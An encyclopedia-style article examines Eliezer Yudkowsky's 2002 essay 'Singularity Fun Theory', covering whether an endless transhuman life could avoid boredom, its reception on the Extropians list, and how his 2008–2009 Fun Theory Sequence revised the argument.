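# Yudkowsky's "Singularity Fun Theory" (2002) and the question of whether a post-Singularity life stays worth living

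## Background: the fear that an endless life would be boring

*Singularity Fun Theory* (2002) is a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, about whether people could enjoy living forever. Yudkowsky considered a future in which technology had abolished ageing, want and danger, and people could make themselves as intelligent as they liked. He thought there would still be things worth doing, even after a million years, and he set out to describe at least one kind of enjoyment that a growing mind could never use up.

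According to *Fun Theory*, a reference entry on the discussion site LessWrong, conservatives routinely cite endless boredom as a decisive argument against research on longer lifespans and against cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. This account comes from people the argument is used against. But the argument also has a serious philosophical defender in Bernard Williams, who held in 1973 that an immortal life would eventually become intolerable to anyone with a recognisably human character.

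The fear that an endless life would be boring combines several worries. People enjoy many things because they are new, and with unlimited time they would run out of new things. Other things matter because somebody would suffer if nobody did them, and a perfectly safe world has no such tasks. More intelligence seems only to bring boredom sooner, since a quick mind tires of a puzzle sooner than a slow one. Someone who could edit their own mind could switch the boredom off, but to many people that seems worse than being bored.

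### What Yudkowsky meant by the Singularity

In early 2002 Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a note to *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he wrote that the Institute's creation in July 2000 had already made much of that plan obsolete. He did a good deal of his thinking in public, on two mailing lists. The Extropians list was for people who wanted to overcome human limits through technology. SL4 was narrower in scope. *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes it as a moderated "topic focus" list for advanced subjects, as opposed to a "free speech" list.

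The word "Singularity" came from the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, and by 2000 it had several meanings. In *Re: What is the singularity?* (2001), Yudkowsky reposted a letter on the subject that *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, a programmers' magazine, had printed in March 2000. Vinge had tried to extrapolate technology in a straight line and found that he could not continue past the point where the future contained beings more intelligent than himself. He called this "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied", by analogy with the centre of a black hole, where known physics fails. Other futurists then began attaching dates and curves to the idea. Some of the curves went to infinity for reasons unrelated to intelligence, such as a fit to world population that reaches infinity in 2029. Yudkowsky wanted to return to the older sense, in which the Singularity is the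 arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, after which present predictions break down.

Yudkowsky had not always insisted on defining the Singularity as the arrival of superhuman intelligence. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), he accepted as allies people who defined it as drastic change caused by accelerating technology. By June 2002 he had less patience with other definitions. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2002) complained that the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected superhuman AI in 2029 but thought the Singularity would not start to tear at human understanding until 2040. That gap makes no sense under Yudkowsky's definition.

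If prediction breaks down at the Singularity, as the definition says, nobody can describe how people will live afterwards, and a philosopher can show at most that some good way of living is possible. Three days before the date on the essay, Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: When Singularity?*, put the Singularity between 2005 and 2020, and more probably between 2008 and 2015. The forecast was wrong, but it helps explain why he treated the boredom of immortals as something to plan for.

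Yudkowsky used "transhuman" for more advanced minds than some of his contemporaries did. The Extropians' *Transhumanist FAQ* defines a transhuman as "a human in transition". The philosopher Bostrom likewise reserves the term for moderately enhanced people, between ordinary humans and the "posthumans" far beyond them. In Yudkowsky's essay, a transhuman is a mind that began as human, or resembles a human one, and has improved well beyond human ability, so Bostrom would call many of these minds posthuman.

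All these people knew one another's work. When the economist Robin Hanson organised a debate on Vinge's idea, he invited 34 people to comment, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg. Thirteen did, and the debate then moved to the Extropians list for two weeks in September 1998 (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*).

### Sphexishness, autopotence and the table legs

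Yudkowsky took two technical words and one horror story from other writers.

"Sphexishness" is the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's word for blind repetition. It comes from *Sphex*, a digger wasp that drags a paralysed cricket to the mouth of its burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, and comes out to fetch the cricket. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp drags it back and inspects the burrow again. In the popular telling, it will repeat this for as long as the experimenter keeps moving the cricket. A human would get fed up, and Yudkowsky used "antisphexishness" for the trait that makes a mind bored by blind repetition.

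Six months before Yudkowsky's essay, Sandberg (2001) argued in *Living Forever*, on the Extropians list, that boredom is adaptive because a creature without it would get stuck in infinite loops too often. He thought one could cope with a very long life by learning to regulate boredom or, better, by filling the time with things that are rewarding and hard. He said that he had a low threshold for boredom but was never bored, because there was always another book or program waiting. He also accepted that someone who keeps changing for long enough will end up very different from the person who started, which worries many people more than tedium does. Some would call that a slow death, but Sandberg thought of himself as a pattern that persists through change, and he saw no reason why everything he valued must eventually be reversed.

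The other technical word is "autopotent", which Yudkowsky credits to Bostrom. An autopotent being has complete knowledge of itself and complete power to change itself. Humans are far from autopotent. Someone learning the piano cannot simply decide to find scales thrilling. An autopotent being could, so it could stop being bored by choosing to.

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), the character Peer is an upload, a person who runs as software in a simulated world. He has set up an "exoself", a program that stands outside his personality and manages it, to impose a new vocation on him at random intervals. He now spends his days turning table legs on a lathe. He has made 162,329 of them and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Before the woodwork, he read the library's higher mathematics and proved new results in group theory that nobody else would ever read.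 Before that he wrote more than three hundred comic operas, and earlier still he studied the human brain for sixty-seven years, until he was satisfied that he understood consciousness. Each pursuit absorbed him completely while it lasted.

Yudkowsky admired the novel but hated this passage. In the 2008 essay *Complex Novelty* he quoted it, called it "utterly horrifying", and said it was no wonder people did not sign up for cryonics if even science fiction writers could imagine nothing better. He thought Peer had done everything worth doing and had only table legs left. One commenter on the essay disagreed, saying that the exoself picks tasks at random and the woodwork just happened to follow several harder ones. Egan's wording supports the commenter's reading. Peer still has mathematics left to do, but he has lost any reason to prefer it to table legs, because whatever the exoself assigns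 him will feel equally fascinating. He is therefore a very good example of what can go wrong when a mind sets its own tastes, but a poor example of a mind that has exhausted its options.

An immortal therefore seems to face a bad choice. An endless life may become unbearable if they can still get bored, but if their boredom is removed, it may become like the wasp's life, however pleasant it feels to them.

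Yudkowsky traced two fears about advanced minds to human intuitions about sphexishness. One is that a clever enough mind will see all problems as the same problem. Children, for example, play noughts and crosses eagerly until they notice that careful play always ends in a draw, and then every game is the same to them. In a 1998 Extropians thread, *Re: Boredom and uploading*, the Danish multimedia artist Max M Rasmussen looked forward to finding chess just as transparent, because he expected to move on to something like checkers in a thousand dimensions. The fear is that there may be nothing to move on to, because mathematics and then conversation might become as boring as chess.

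The other fear concerns self-knowledge. A mind with a full view of its own workings could look down to the lowest level, where everything is mechanical. A person who could watch their own neurons while listening to a string quartet would see the same few kinds of event billions of times over, and the worry is that they would find it hard to stay moved by the music. There is also the plainer fear that ten thousand or a million years is a very long time to fill.

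### What he had already written

Yudkowsky had been writing about life after the Singularity since at least 1998, when he published *Singularity Analysis*, subtitled "A Series of Educated Guesses". His clearest early statement about boredom came in July 2001, in the same Extropians discussion as Sandberg's. A contributor signing as Zero Powers had conceded that there would always be something left to learn, but wrote that he would be bored once it took 99.9% of his effort to make a 0.1% advance. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Living Forever*, called this the pessimistic theory and contrasted it with an optimistic one. He was already using the term "Fun Space" for the set of activities that a given mind could find new and worth doing, and the optimistic theory holds that this space grows exponentially with processing power.

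Yudkowsky concluded from this that an intelligence able to grow even at logarithmic speed would never run out of fun, and a little algebra shows why. If a mind has processing power *p*, and each additional amount *u* doubles its Fun Space, its supply of fun is *F*₀ · 2^(*p*/*u*), where *F*₀ is a constant. A mind that uses up fun at a steady rate *r* will have used *rt* after a subjective time *t*. To stay ahead, it needs *p* to be at least *u* · log₂(*rt*/*F*₀), which grows only as the logarithm of time.

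He also claimed that a brain of fixed size, "probably a small multiple" of human capacity, could live through the present age of the universe at a trillion times human speed, or roughly 10²² subjective years, without exhausting its options. If an ordinary brain can have a century of fun before running out, the larger brain needs about 67 doublings of that supply. Whether a small multiple of human capacity can provide them depends entirely on *u*, for which Yudkowsky gave no figure. If each doubling requires one more human brain's worth of processing, the mind has to be 68 times human size.

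Yudkowsky's evidence for the exponential was "observed anthropological history", meaning that gains in intelligence had so far opened up more than they closed off. That is some evidence against Zero Powers, whose theory predicts that each gain should open up less than the last. But the record covers only one lineage over a fairly short range of intelligence, far less than 67 doublings.

Yudkowsky then raised the possibility that a good life requires more than a supply of fresh problems, and that the mind itself must grow by some minimum percentage in each stretch of subjective time. A mind growing by even 1% per subjective century would double about every seven thousand years, and after a million years it would need some 10⁴³ times its original processing power. He suggested that people might need exotic physics to make room for this growth. Avoiding boredom takes only logarithmic growth,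 so a universe with enough room to prevent boredom might still be too small for this exponential kind of personal development. Yudkowsky left the problem unresolved, saying that the present task is to reach the point where people have it.

The July post was about quantity and did not explain why solving problems should feel good. For that, Yudkowsky refers readers of the 2002 essay to *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length study that the Singularity Institute published on 15 June 2001. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* examined how an artificial mind might differ from a human one and how far its designers could choose the differences. It discussed pain and pleasure under the heading "Selfishness is an Evolved Trait". According to Yudkowsky's summary in the essay, humans have a general system of pleasure and pain, and within it a set of separate drives that helped their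 ancestors survive. If the drives are products of evolution, then a mind could in principle have different ones, and people could alter their own. People could escape boredom this way, but Peer did exactly that, so Yudkowsky needed a way to tell good alterations from bad ones.

In the same book, one of his quick summaries of what a friendly AI would bring about included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". A reader who accepts that goal will want to know what people are supposed to do once they reach it.

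### Publication and first reception

The essay is dated 25 January 2002, and by 27 January members of the Extropians list were discussing it in a thread that had begun as an argument about the basis of ethics. In *RE: Singularity Fun Theory*, Rafal Smigrodzki (2002) responded to a passage in which Yudkowsky worried that a friendly universe might leave no room for altruism, since nobody would ever need rescuing. Smigrodzki doubted that a reliably friendly universe was possible. He argued that the more complex a thing is, the more ways it can be harmed. A stone can only be crushed or melted, whereas a human being can also be tortured or "harrowed by guilt". He thought transhumans would have troubles that people today cannot imagine. If he was right, they would not run out of things that matter, but they would never be free of danger.

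Smigrodzki's other, more fundamental remark was that the ethical value of altruism would be doubtful if some part of the universe did become perfectly safe. People value altruism, he wrote, because it helped their ancestors survive, not because of a categorical imperative. Where it no longer protected anyone, the case for preserving it would presumably be doubtful too. Yudkowsky could not easily dismiss this argument, because he also explained human emotions by their evolutionary history. Smigrodzki still liked the arguments for transhuman fun and hoped to try some of them out one day.

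The subject came up again in May, after Eugen Leitl asked on the list what a mature civilisation would do once it had put every available atom to use. Robert Bradbury proposed exploring the possibilities of nanotechnology, or inventing new art until it became uninteresting, and then pressing the suspend button until one's protons decayed. In *Re: Post Singularity Earth*, Yudkowsky (2002) replied only "You have fun", with a link to the essay. The essay was then on sysopmind.com. It is now on his personal site, yudkowsky.net, where he lists it as "A Theory of Fun", and it carries a note that his later Fun Theory Sequence has made it obsolete.

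## The 2002 essay and its argument, step by step

Yudkowsky wanted to show that a mind with infinite time could have infinite fun in at least one way that people today would find "philosophically acceptable". One such way is enough to answer the fear that every kind of enjoyment must run out. He did not try to describe the best possible life for a transhuman, and he warned that the theory was at an early stage and that readers should not expect a full mathematical analysis.

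Yudkowsky's candidate was solving complex new problems that break into sub-problems and then into still smaller ones. He never defined "philosophically acceptable", but he used the phrase to rule out two cases. A mind must not stay entertained merely because someone has disabled its boredom, as Peer's exoself did with the table legs. It also must not bliss out by stimulating its pleasure centre directly, with no activity behind the pleasure. Yudkowsky also wanted to limit the computing power that fun requires, which might grow exponentially if each new portion required what Hofstadter calls "jumping out of the system", a leap to a wholly new point of view.

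### Boredom at the lowest level

Yudkowsky began with the fear that a mind able to see its own workings would find them dull. He imagined Carol, a person of ordinary intelligence who has to carry out by hand the steps of a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The machine's computation is a superintelligence having fun. Carol quickly gets bored because she attends only to a few repeated operations and cannot see the thoughts they add up to.

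The superintelligence has an advantage over Carol because it can also see the higher levels. It also has good reason to look at the lowest level only rarely. Being aware of a computation takes a lot of additional computation, so a mind that watched all of its own steps would use most of its resources for watching. Yudkowsky expected such a mind to have something more like an inward-facing sense that registers only unusual events, and he proposed exempting this sense from boredom. He compared it to the human visual cortex, which does not tire of processing its input. Ordinary boredom could apply again if the mind deliberately turned its full attention to a low-level event.

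Peer's exoself also switches off boredom with something repetitive, so Yudkowsky needed to explain why his own exemption was different. In the essay he only called it acceptable. He gave a reason five days later on the Extropians list, in a reply to Phil Osborn. Osborn had suggested that life might stay satisfying if pleasure accelerated, the acceleration itself accelerated, and so on without end. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: The Quest for the Purpose of Life*, pointed out that the exponential function e^*x* already does this. He argued that a mind that monitored its own pleasure level would learn to predict e^*x* as fast as *x*², and would find both equally repetitive.

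To stay unpredictable, the pleasure level would have to follow something like the busy beaver function, which gives the largest number of marks that a Turing machine with *N* states can print before halting. No program can compute this function for every *N*, so no mind could reduce it to a rule. But its values soon become absurdly large, rising from 13 for four states to at least 4,098 for five and more than 10⁸⁶⁵ for six. Yudkowsky saw no way, even in theory, to avoid repetition in the pleasure counter or the lowest level, so he exempted both from boredom.

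That reason suggests a workable rule that a mind may switch off its boredom only with repetition it cannot avoid. Peer breaks the rule, since he could always do something other than woodwork. The rule also helps against an objection from a commenter on *Complex Novelty*, who argued that every problem eventually falls into one class, "problems", so that solving number 162,329 becomes as dull as carving that many table legs. Repetition at that level of abstraction is unavoidable too, because anything a person does belongs to some class. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), Yudkowsky exempted the very top and very bottom levels and looked for novelty in between. It remains unclear where the middle begins and ends, and a mind that wanted an easy life could apply the exemption very broadly.

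### Fun Space

The other fear about clever minds is that they generalise too well. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube. Someone who has never seen anything like it has to solve some deep problems to work it out, and that is fun. Solving another scrambled Cube afterwards may be relaxing, but it is much less fun. To have more fun, the solver has to invent a new game, such as looking at a Cube scrambled by only a few turns and working out how to reverse exactly those turns.

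A more intelligent mind uses up new problems faster. A human might see a four-dimensional Rubik's Cube as a new problem, while a transhuman might see it as one it has already solved. Yudkowsky accepted this, but thought it showed only that human-level challenges bore transhumans. Humans are likewise bored by problems that could occupy apes for years, and they have more interesting problems of their own. He therefore kept the optimistic theory of his July 2001 post, in which Fun Space grows exponentially while the mind grows linearly.

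Yudkowsky began by arguing that there is no shortage of problems, at least in number. A specification *n* bits long can take 2^*n* different forms, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible problems. Ten bits allow 1,024, and 300 bits allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

But a problem that can be stated isn't necessarily fun. A mind may be unable to understand it, or may have nothing left to learn from it. Rubik's Cube, for example, has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, and 66 bits are enough to specify any one. Each position is technically a separate problem, but a person who has learned a general method can solve them all and finds hardly any of them new.

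Suppose a mind finds a fraction *g*(*n*) of all *n*-bit problems both understandable and new. The fun available at that length is then *g*(*n*) · 2^*n*. If the fraction halves with every extra bit, longer problems offer no more fun in total than shorter ones. Counting specifications cannot rule this out, and it doesn't determine how much longer a problem a more intelligent mind can handle. If doubling a mind's intelligence lets it handle only one more bit, then even with a constant fraction its Fun Space only doubles too, so Fun Space grows linearly with intelligence, not exponentially.

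Yudkowsky acknowledged the gap, writing that a demonstration for either the number of comprehensible problems or the amount of fun would require a more mathematical theory than he had. He instead offered the experience of "moving to the human level from the ape level", the same kind of evidence he had used against Zero Powers. But apes and humans give only two points, which a straight line fits as well as an exponential does. Much of the difference is also cultural. People had brains like ours for many thousands of years before anyone played chess or did algebra, so some of the growth in human Fun Space came from accumulated knowledge rather than greater intelligence.

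Yudkowsky's argument could have worked with slower growth in Fun Space. As he explained to Osborn, a mind must eventually exhaust any finite Fun Space, and a more intelligent mind exhausts a given one faster, but it can also understand a larger one. Suppose a mind grows in stages, and at stage *k* it has an amount of fun *F*ₖ and uses it up at a rate *c*ₖ. The stage then lasts for a time *F*ₖ/*c*ₖ. If the supply and the rate of use both double at every stage, all the stages last equally long, so an endless series of them lasts forever. The mind runs out only if the rate of use outgrows the supply quickly enough. For example, if each stage lasts half as long as the one before, the whole series lasts only twice as long as the first stage. In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky later conceded that fun problems are much rarer than representable ones, but thought that growth as slow as *N*² would be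 plenty.

Even at a slower rate, Yudkowsky still needs growth that never stops, and the step from ape to human cannot show that such growth is possible. Physics may not allow it, as Yudkowsky (2009) acknowledged in *Continuous Improvement* when he calculated how soon steady percentage gains reach physical limits.

Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) ran into the same difficulty when they tried to make Fun Space precise in *Artificial Fun*. They represented minds and pieces of information as strings, and defined a function that is true when a given mind would have fun with a given string. The mind must be able to turn the string into knowledge efficiently, and must either be doing so for the first time ("novelty fun") or enjoy the process regardless ("process fun"). Their example was the infinity of prime numbers. Euclid's proof offered both kinds of fun, while Euler, who already knew the result,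 could still enjoy finding a different proof.

There are infinitely many strings and infinitely many ways to process them, but Ziesche and Yampolskiy could not prove that the function is true infinitely often. They also could not formally answer whether a human mind can reach an infinite part of Fun Space, and thought it almost certain that some human minds cannot. Their definition is looser than Yudkowsky's, since it would count Peer's table legs as process fun, so the proof would be even harder under his.

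### Emotions and Infinite Fun Space

Yudkowsky asked whether an endless supply of purely abstract problems could motivate anyone for a million years, and concluded that the mind would also have to care about them. He looked at eating to see how an existing human drive works. Fat tastes better than lettuce because fat was far more valuable fifty thousand years ago, when people were struggling to survive. Tastes, smells and textures combine, so the set of possible meals, which he called Food Space, is far larger than the set of basic sensations.

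Food Space is still finite. If the palate can distinguish *m* levels in each of *k* qualities, there are at most *m*^*k* different flavours, and this number stays fixed unless the palate changes. Yudkowsky thought that people don't tire of eating partly because they had to eat repeatedly, so evolution set their boredom with it artificially low. Eating has also lost its connection with achievement, since few people now hunt or gather their food.

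Yudkowsky ranked several ways for an uploaded person to go on enjoying food. They could eat a million bags of crisps in a virtual world without gaining weight, which he called "very philosophically unenlightened". Trying every good meal until none was left was only slightly better. They could connect the appetite to an entirely nonhuman sense, but if that sense were no more complex than taste, it would become boring just as soon. The worst choices were to switch on the sensation of good taste with no experience attached, or to stimulate the pleasure centre directly.

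This ranking depends on a judgement that Yudkowsky did not defend. He had shown that Food Space runs out, but direct stimulation need not, so he could not reject blissing out on that ground. He rejected it because he thought pleasure should come from doing something. Someone who values only pleasure would see no reason to solve problems to get it.

Yudkowsky's solution was to attach redesigned emotional drives to the unbounded supply of problems. He called the result an Infinite Fun Space, in which the supply keeps growing and the mind stays emotionally involved. He thought the social emotions could grow in the same way, through increasingly complex games between many players. Some new attachments would be a step down. Connecting the sex drive to the Rubik's Cube would be one example, because the Cube is probably less complex than sex and only one person can play.

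Emotional involvement, for Yudkowsky, meant that a mind working on a problem should find rewards in the sub-tasks and their parts as well as in the final answer. Eating works this way, since people enjoy the taste, the smell and the chewing rather than waiting for a reward in proportion to the calories. When the mind can measure how close it is to finishing a sub-task, its tension and anticipation should rise as it gets closer. Yudkowsky also required that the mind never reward itself for steps so simple that they come from a small, fixed set, and that it have the joy of discovering something new at the highest level throughout the work.

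The restriction on simple steps means that steps below some level of complexity can't be rewarded. A Rubik's Cube has only 18 single moves, counting quarter and half turns of each face. A solver who felt a thrill at each turn would be in the same position as the wasp. The thrill has to come from something larger, such as finding a sequence that moves three corners and leaves everything else in place. Below that level the mind should feel neither pleasure nor boredom, which fits the exemption Yudkowsky had already made for low-level introspection.

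At this point he also claimed more than he had promised. Near the start of the essay, he had called his account of fun sufficient but not necessary and allowed that other types might exist. He now proposed that emotional involvement in an ever-expanding space of new problems was a "necessary and sufficient condition" for inexhaustible and acceptable fun. The two statements are just about compatible if all the other types eventually run out, but he gave no argument that they do. A commenter on *Complex Novelty* suggested a possible exception, a craftsman who could pursue the perfect table leg forever because perfection is unattainable. Yudkowsky might answer that each finer flaw is a new problem. He did not need the stronger claim in any case, because he had set out to find only one inexhaustible kind of fun.

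### Altruism in a safe world

Some emotions are harder to carry over because they suit a dangerous universe. If humanity succeeds in making the world safe, nobody will be able to save the life of someone they love. Yudkowsky did not think this alone was a serious loss, since many people today never save their spouse's life and do not feel emotionally poorer for it. He worried more that people might never be able to do anything for each other that they could not do for themselves.

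A person can help a loved one, in the sense Yudkowsky cared about, only if the loved one wants something very much and cannot get it alone. He thought games could provide such goals. His example was helping someone conquer a kingdom in *EverQuest*, an online role-playing game, though he admitted he had never played it and did not know whether the example was realistic. The help matters only if the loved one wants the kingdom badly enough to be unhappy without it. A safe world might therefore need managed unhappiness, a limited amount of unfulfilled desire that people deliberately keep.

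Yudkowsky considered two alternatives. In the first, people could adjust their emotions so that giving someone a great benefit felt as satisfying as saving them from disaster, and then nobody would have to be unhappy. In the second, the loved one would feel unhappy about the missing kingdom only if their exoself predicted that they would conquer one someday, perhaps in the very distant future. He preferred this more intricate arrangement, under which nobody would grieve over something they could never have. But if the loved one would have won the kingdom anyway, the helper has only shortened the wait.

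Yudkowsky was not sure that managed unhappiness belonged in a transhuman life. Our emotions are suited to a world in which people are sometimes unhappy, but that may not be a good reason to bring unhappiness into a world that could do without it. He also asked whether unhappiness is real if the sufferer could switch it off, and whether someone helping the sufferer would feel the problem was artificial. He was inclined to remove either the feeling that only unavoidable troubles are real or the temptation to use the switch.

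*Fun Theory in EverQuest*, an essay by a former player, offers some evidence about Yudkowsky's example. Groups had at most six members, each with a role, and characters such as the Cleric were practically useless alone. The player regretted choosing a Necromancer, who could manage without a group. A single death could wipe out hours of effort, and the player remembered screaming and throwing things, though the pain was probably no worse than a stubbed toe. So a game with no physical danger can make people depend on each other and mind losing. The losses hurt even though the player could have quit at any time. But quitting a game does not erase the disappointment, whereas an autopotent being could erase it, and the *EverQuest* example cannot settle that harder case.

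Yudkowsky also asked whether a simulation could give people the experience of rescuing someone. He imagined a person living through an episode of the television series *The X-Files* as Scully, who must save her partner Mulder, while an AI plays Mulder and everyone else. The usual suggestion is to remove the player's memory that it is a simulation, but then it is unclear whether the Scully who suffers is the person who agreed to take part. If she has a bad moment, her right to decide for herself might require someone to take her out of the simulation, and she might not want the original person's memories back.

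Alternatively, Scully could keep her memories but change her emotions, so that she was just as desperate to save Mulder from flesh-eating chimpanzees while knowing that he was a puppet. Yudkowsky thought this might cross the line from re-engineering emotions into self-delusion, and preferred games with real people in them. He did not say where the line was, but his examples suggest that it depends on whether the emotion responds to something real. The person who wants the kingdom really is unhappy, even if they could have chosen not to be, so the wish to help them is a response to a fact. Scully's desperation is not, because both Mulder and the danger are imaginary.

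He was less worried about other losses. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had suggested that part of the charm of emotions is that people cannot control them. Yudkowsky saw nothing wrong with changing the mind so that the thought of controlling an emotion no longer made it feel fake. He did not mind if altruism became rare, provided that everyone got at least one chance at it. He was also content to let emotions tied to personal danger disappear with the danger, writing that life does not become less meaningful "if you are never, ever afraid of snakes".

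### The limits he stated

Yudkowsky claimed to have found one solution that humans can understand, though there might be better ones. He did not present any of this as a forecast, which his definition of the Singularity ruled out. He also assumed that minds will keep part of the human cognitive architecture indefinitely, an assumption he called "rather shaky". The argument depends on it heavily, because a mind must grow far beyond the human level to keep finding new problems but still feel anticipation, boredom and the joy of discovery in something like the human way.

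Yudkowsky also admitted that the redesigned drives would be arbitrary. An urge to solve puzzles is not inherently better than an urge to eat. He argued in defence that human drives are also arbitrary, and repetitive: "Humans have even been known to eat more than one Pringle!" The comparison supports his claim that transhuman life could improve on ours, but the new drives would still be arbitrary, and he said that nobody could yet know whether that problem has a solution. If an objective morality turned out to exist, he thought, fun would probably have little to do with what really matters, and the paper would be "totally irrelevant".

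Finally, Yudkowsky warned writers that his theory would not help them set enjoyable stories in a post-Singularity world. People in such a world would need emotional adjustments that present-day readers have not had, so our own world will make more emotional sense to us. He did not take this to mean that the future would be dull, since human emotions are adapted to a hostile universe. But he had relied on those same emotions when he recoiled from a life of making table legs and from blissing out. The essay gives no reason why readers should distrust their feeling that a safe world is boring but trust their feeling that a life of making table legs is horrible.

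Yudkowsky thought the present had one advantage over any later period, because nobody will ever have a better chance to save the world. He wrote that people should do it for the world's sake and not for the warm feeling, since the world matters more by a factor of "at least six billion or so", but he saw nothing wrong with also enjoying the feeling.

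## From the essay to the Fun Theory Sequence, 2002 to 2009

Yudkowsky returned to the subject almost seven years later on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog he shared with Robin Hanson. From 17 December 2008 he published more than two dozen posts about what would make life in a good future worth living. On 25 January 2009 he posted a guide that arranged them by topic as the Fun Theory Sequence. The next day he added *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), a summary for authors and futurists who want to imagine a world people would like to live in. All the posts moved to LessWrong after the site launched in March 2009.

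The sequence covers much more than the essay, including work, sex, politics and the harm that extra choices can do. Yudkowsky had also changed his mind about morality.

### A different view of morality

In 2002 Yudkowsky allowed that an objective morality, one that holds regardless of what anyone wants, might exist and might make fun irrelevant. In mid-2008 he argued instead for a naturalistic account, in which human values have no source outside human beings. The way to test a claim about the good life, on this account, is to ask what people would want for themselves and others after careful thought. The 2002 caveat no longer applies, because this account has no higher standard by which fun could turn out not to matter.

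The new view also gave Yudkowsky an answer to Smigrodzki, who had doubted that altruism would keep its value once it no longer protected anyone. Evolution made people care about certain things because caring helped their ancestors reproduce, but people now care about those things for their own sake; they enjoy sex, for example, even when they use birth control.

It may also have made him more cautious about altering minds. In the essay he was willing to rewire emotions freely, and saw no point in "being too faithful to the human mode of existence". *31 Laws of Fun* advised authors to consider changing the environment before altering minds, and then to prefer small alterations to big ones. He said that altering minds was difficult and ethically risky. If human values are the only standard, editing them also changes the standard, which is another reason to go slowly.

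The post *Changing Emotions* makes this case for caution, and two other posts revise what the essay said about games and altruism. In *Emotional Involvement*, Yudkowsky argued that playing one excellent video game after another is not enough for a life, because nothing in one game has consequences in the next. Commenters objected that online worlds carry on after the player leaves, and that players keep the skills and friendships they gain there. Yudkowsky had some sympathy with this, but doubted that anyone could sustain a life on games without some science, art and politics. In *Higher Purpose*, he accepted that a good future will run short of victims to rescue, but thought people would still care about friends, truth, freedom and common projects. This makes managed unhappiness less important, since people can care about something outside themselves without anyone being in trouble.

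Four posts deal most directly with the essay's main claims: *Complex Novelty*, *Continuous Improvement*, *In Praise of Boredom* and *Serious Stories* (2009).

| Claim in the 2002 essay | Later post | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level repetition need not be boring | *In Praise of Boredom* | Kept, and extended to the highest level |
| Fun Space grows exponentially with intelligence | *Complex Novelty* | Weakened: much slower growth would do |
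| Infinite time allows infinite fun | *Continuous Improvement* | Qualified: physics may not allow the time |
| New problems need emotions attached to them | *Emotional Involvement* | Kept, with lasting consequences added |
| People can redesign emotions as needed | *Changing Emotions* | Changed: slowly, and with great care |
| Altruism may need managed unhappiness | *Higher Purpose* | Changed: people can care without victims |
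| Nobody can write an enjoyable post-Singularity story | *Serious Stories* | Withdrawn, for worlds that keep some pain |

### Complex Novelty and the Busy Beaver

In *Complex Novelty* Yudkowsky explained more exactly how a mind uses up its fun. A novice who works out the Rubik's Cube learns general ideas, such as parity and the "operator", a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest almost unchanged. Learning is fun, but "you can't have the same stroke of genius twice". The ideas also apply to the next Cube, and probably to a four-dimensional one, so the novice can't learn them again from later puzzles of the same kind.

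Yudkowsky thought that fun problems are those that are neither trivial nor impossible. As a mind learns, some problems become too easy to be fun, while others that used to be impossible become solvable. Someone who has solved the Rubik's Cube, for example, will find it easier to invent group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. Yudkowsky also thought that some insights need a larger or better-designed brain, however long one studies. He took Greg Egan to believe instead that humans can understand anything that can be understood.

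Yudkowsky's fallback was that fun grows as *N*², where *N* is the size of a mind in bits. This was meant to give a mind far more fun than it could use before moving on to the next level. It is a large concession, since at 300 bits *N*² is only 90,000, a tiny fraction of the problems such a mind can represent.

Whether *N*² is enough depends on how fast a growing mind uses up fun. Suppose the mind grows steadily, so that *N* = *bt* at time *t*, and its Fun Space is *aN*², or *ab*²*t*². If it uses fun at a constant rate, its total use grows in proportion to *t*, and the surplus keeps growing forever. But larger minds learn faster. If the rate of use is *cN*, the total used by time *t* is *cbt*²/2, which grows in proportion to *t*², as the supply does. The mind then stays ahead only if it grows fast enough, with *b* greater than *c*/(2*a*).

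Yudkowsky also considered the possibility that deep insights run out, leaving a mind thrilled to learn that 845 × 109 is 92,105. He argued against this using the Busy Beaver numbers, which he had brought up with Osborn in 2002. This time BB(*N*) stood for the most steps an *N*-state machine can take from a blank tape before halting, not the most marks it can print. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Anyone who knew BB(*N*) could tell whether any *N*-state machine ever halts, because a machine still running after BB(*N*) steps will run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer that question for every machine, so the Busy Beaver numbers are uncomputable.

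Yudkowsky inferred that each new record-holding machine probably behaves in some new and interesting way. He wrote that, in the limit of infinite time, the numbers offer something like "an infinite sequence of learnable deep insights", with no general insight that could replace them all. He called this suggestive but not conclusive.

Part of the argument is sound. If a finite set of insights were enough to work out every Busy Beaver number, a program could apply them, and Turing's result rules that out. So there are infinitely many separate facts. But a fact that nobody can derive from simpler ones need not be deep. For example, a long record of coin tosses has no shorter summary, but there is nothing in it to learn.

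Research since 2008 on the Busy Beaver numbers gives a better idea of what such facts are like. In 2008, the fifth value was only believed to be 47,176,870, the running time of a machine found in 1989. The bbchallenge Collaboration (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, proved it with the Coq proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof. The proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines halts, and it established the first new value in more than forty years.

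The sixth value remains unknown. Yudkowsky quoted a lower bound of about 2.5 × 10^2,879. The current bound is 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1, which a contributor known as mxdys found in June 2025, according to the *BB(6)* page on bbchallenge's wiki. The double arrow stands for a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power 10¹⁰. The bound is therefore a tower of tens whose height is a second tower, and the height of the second is a third tower of about eight tens. Even the much smaller bound from 2022 has more digits than the universe has atoms (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

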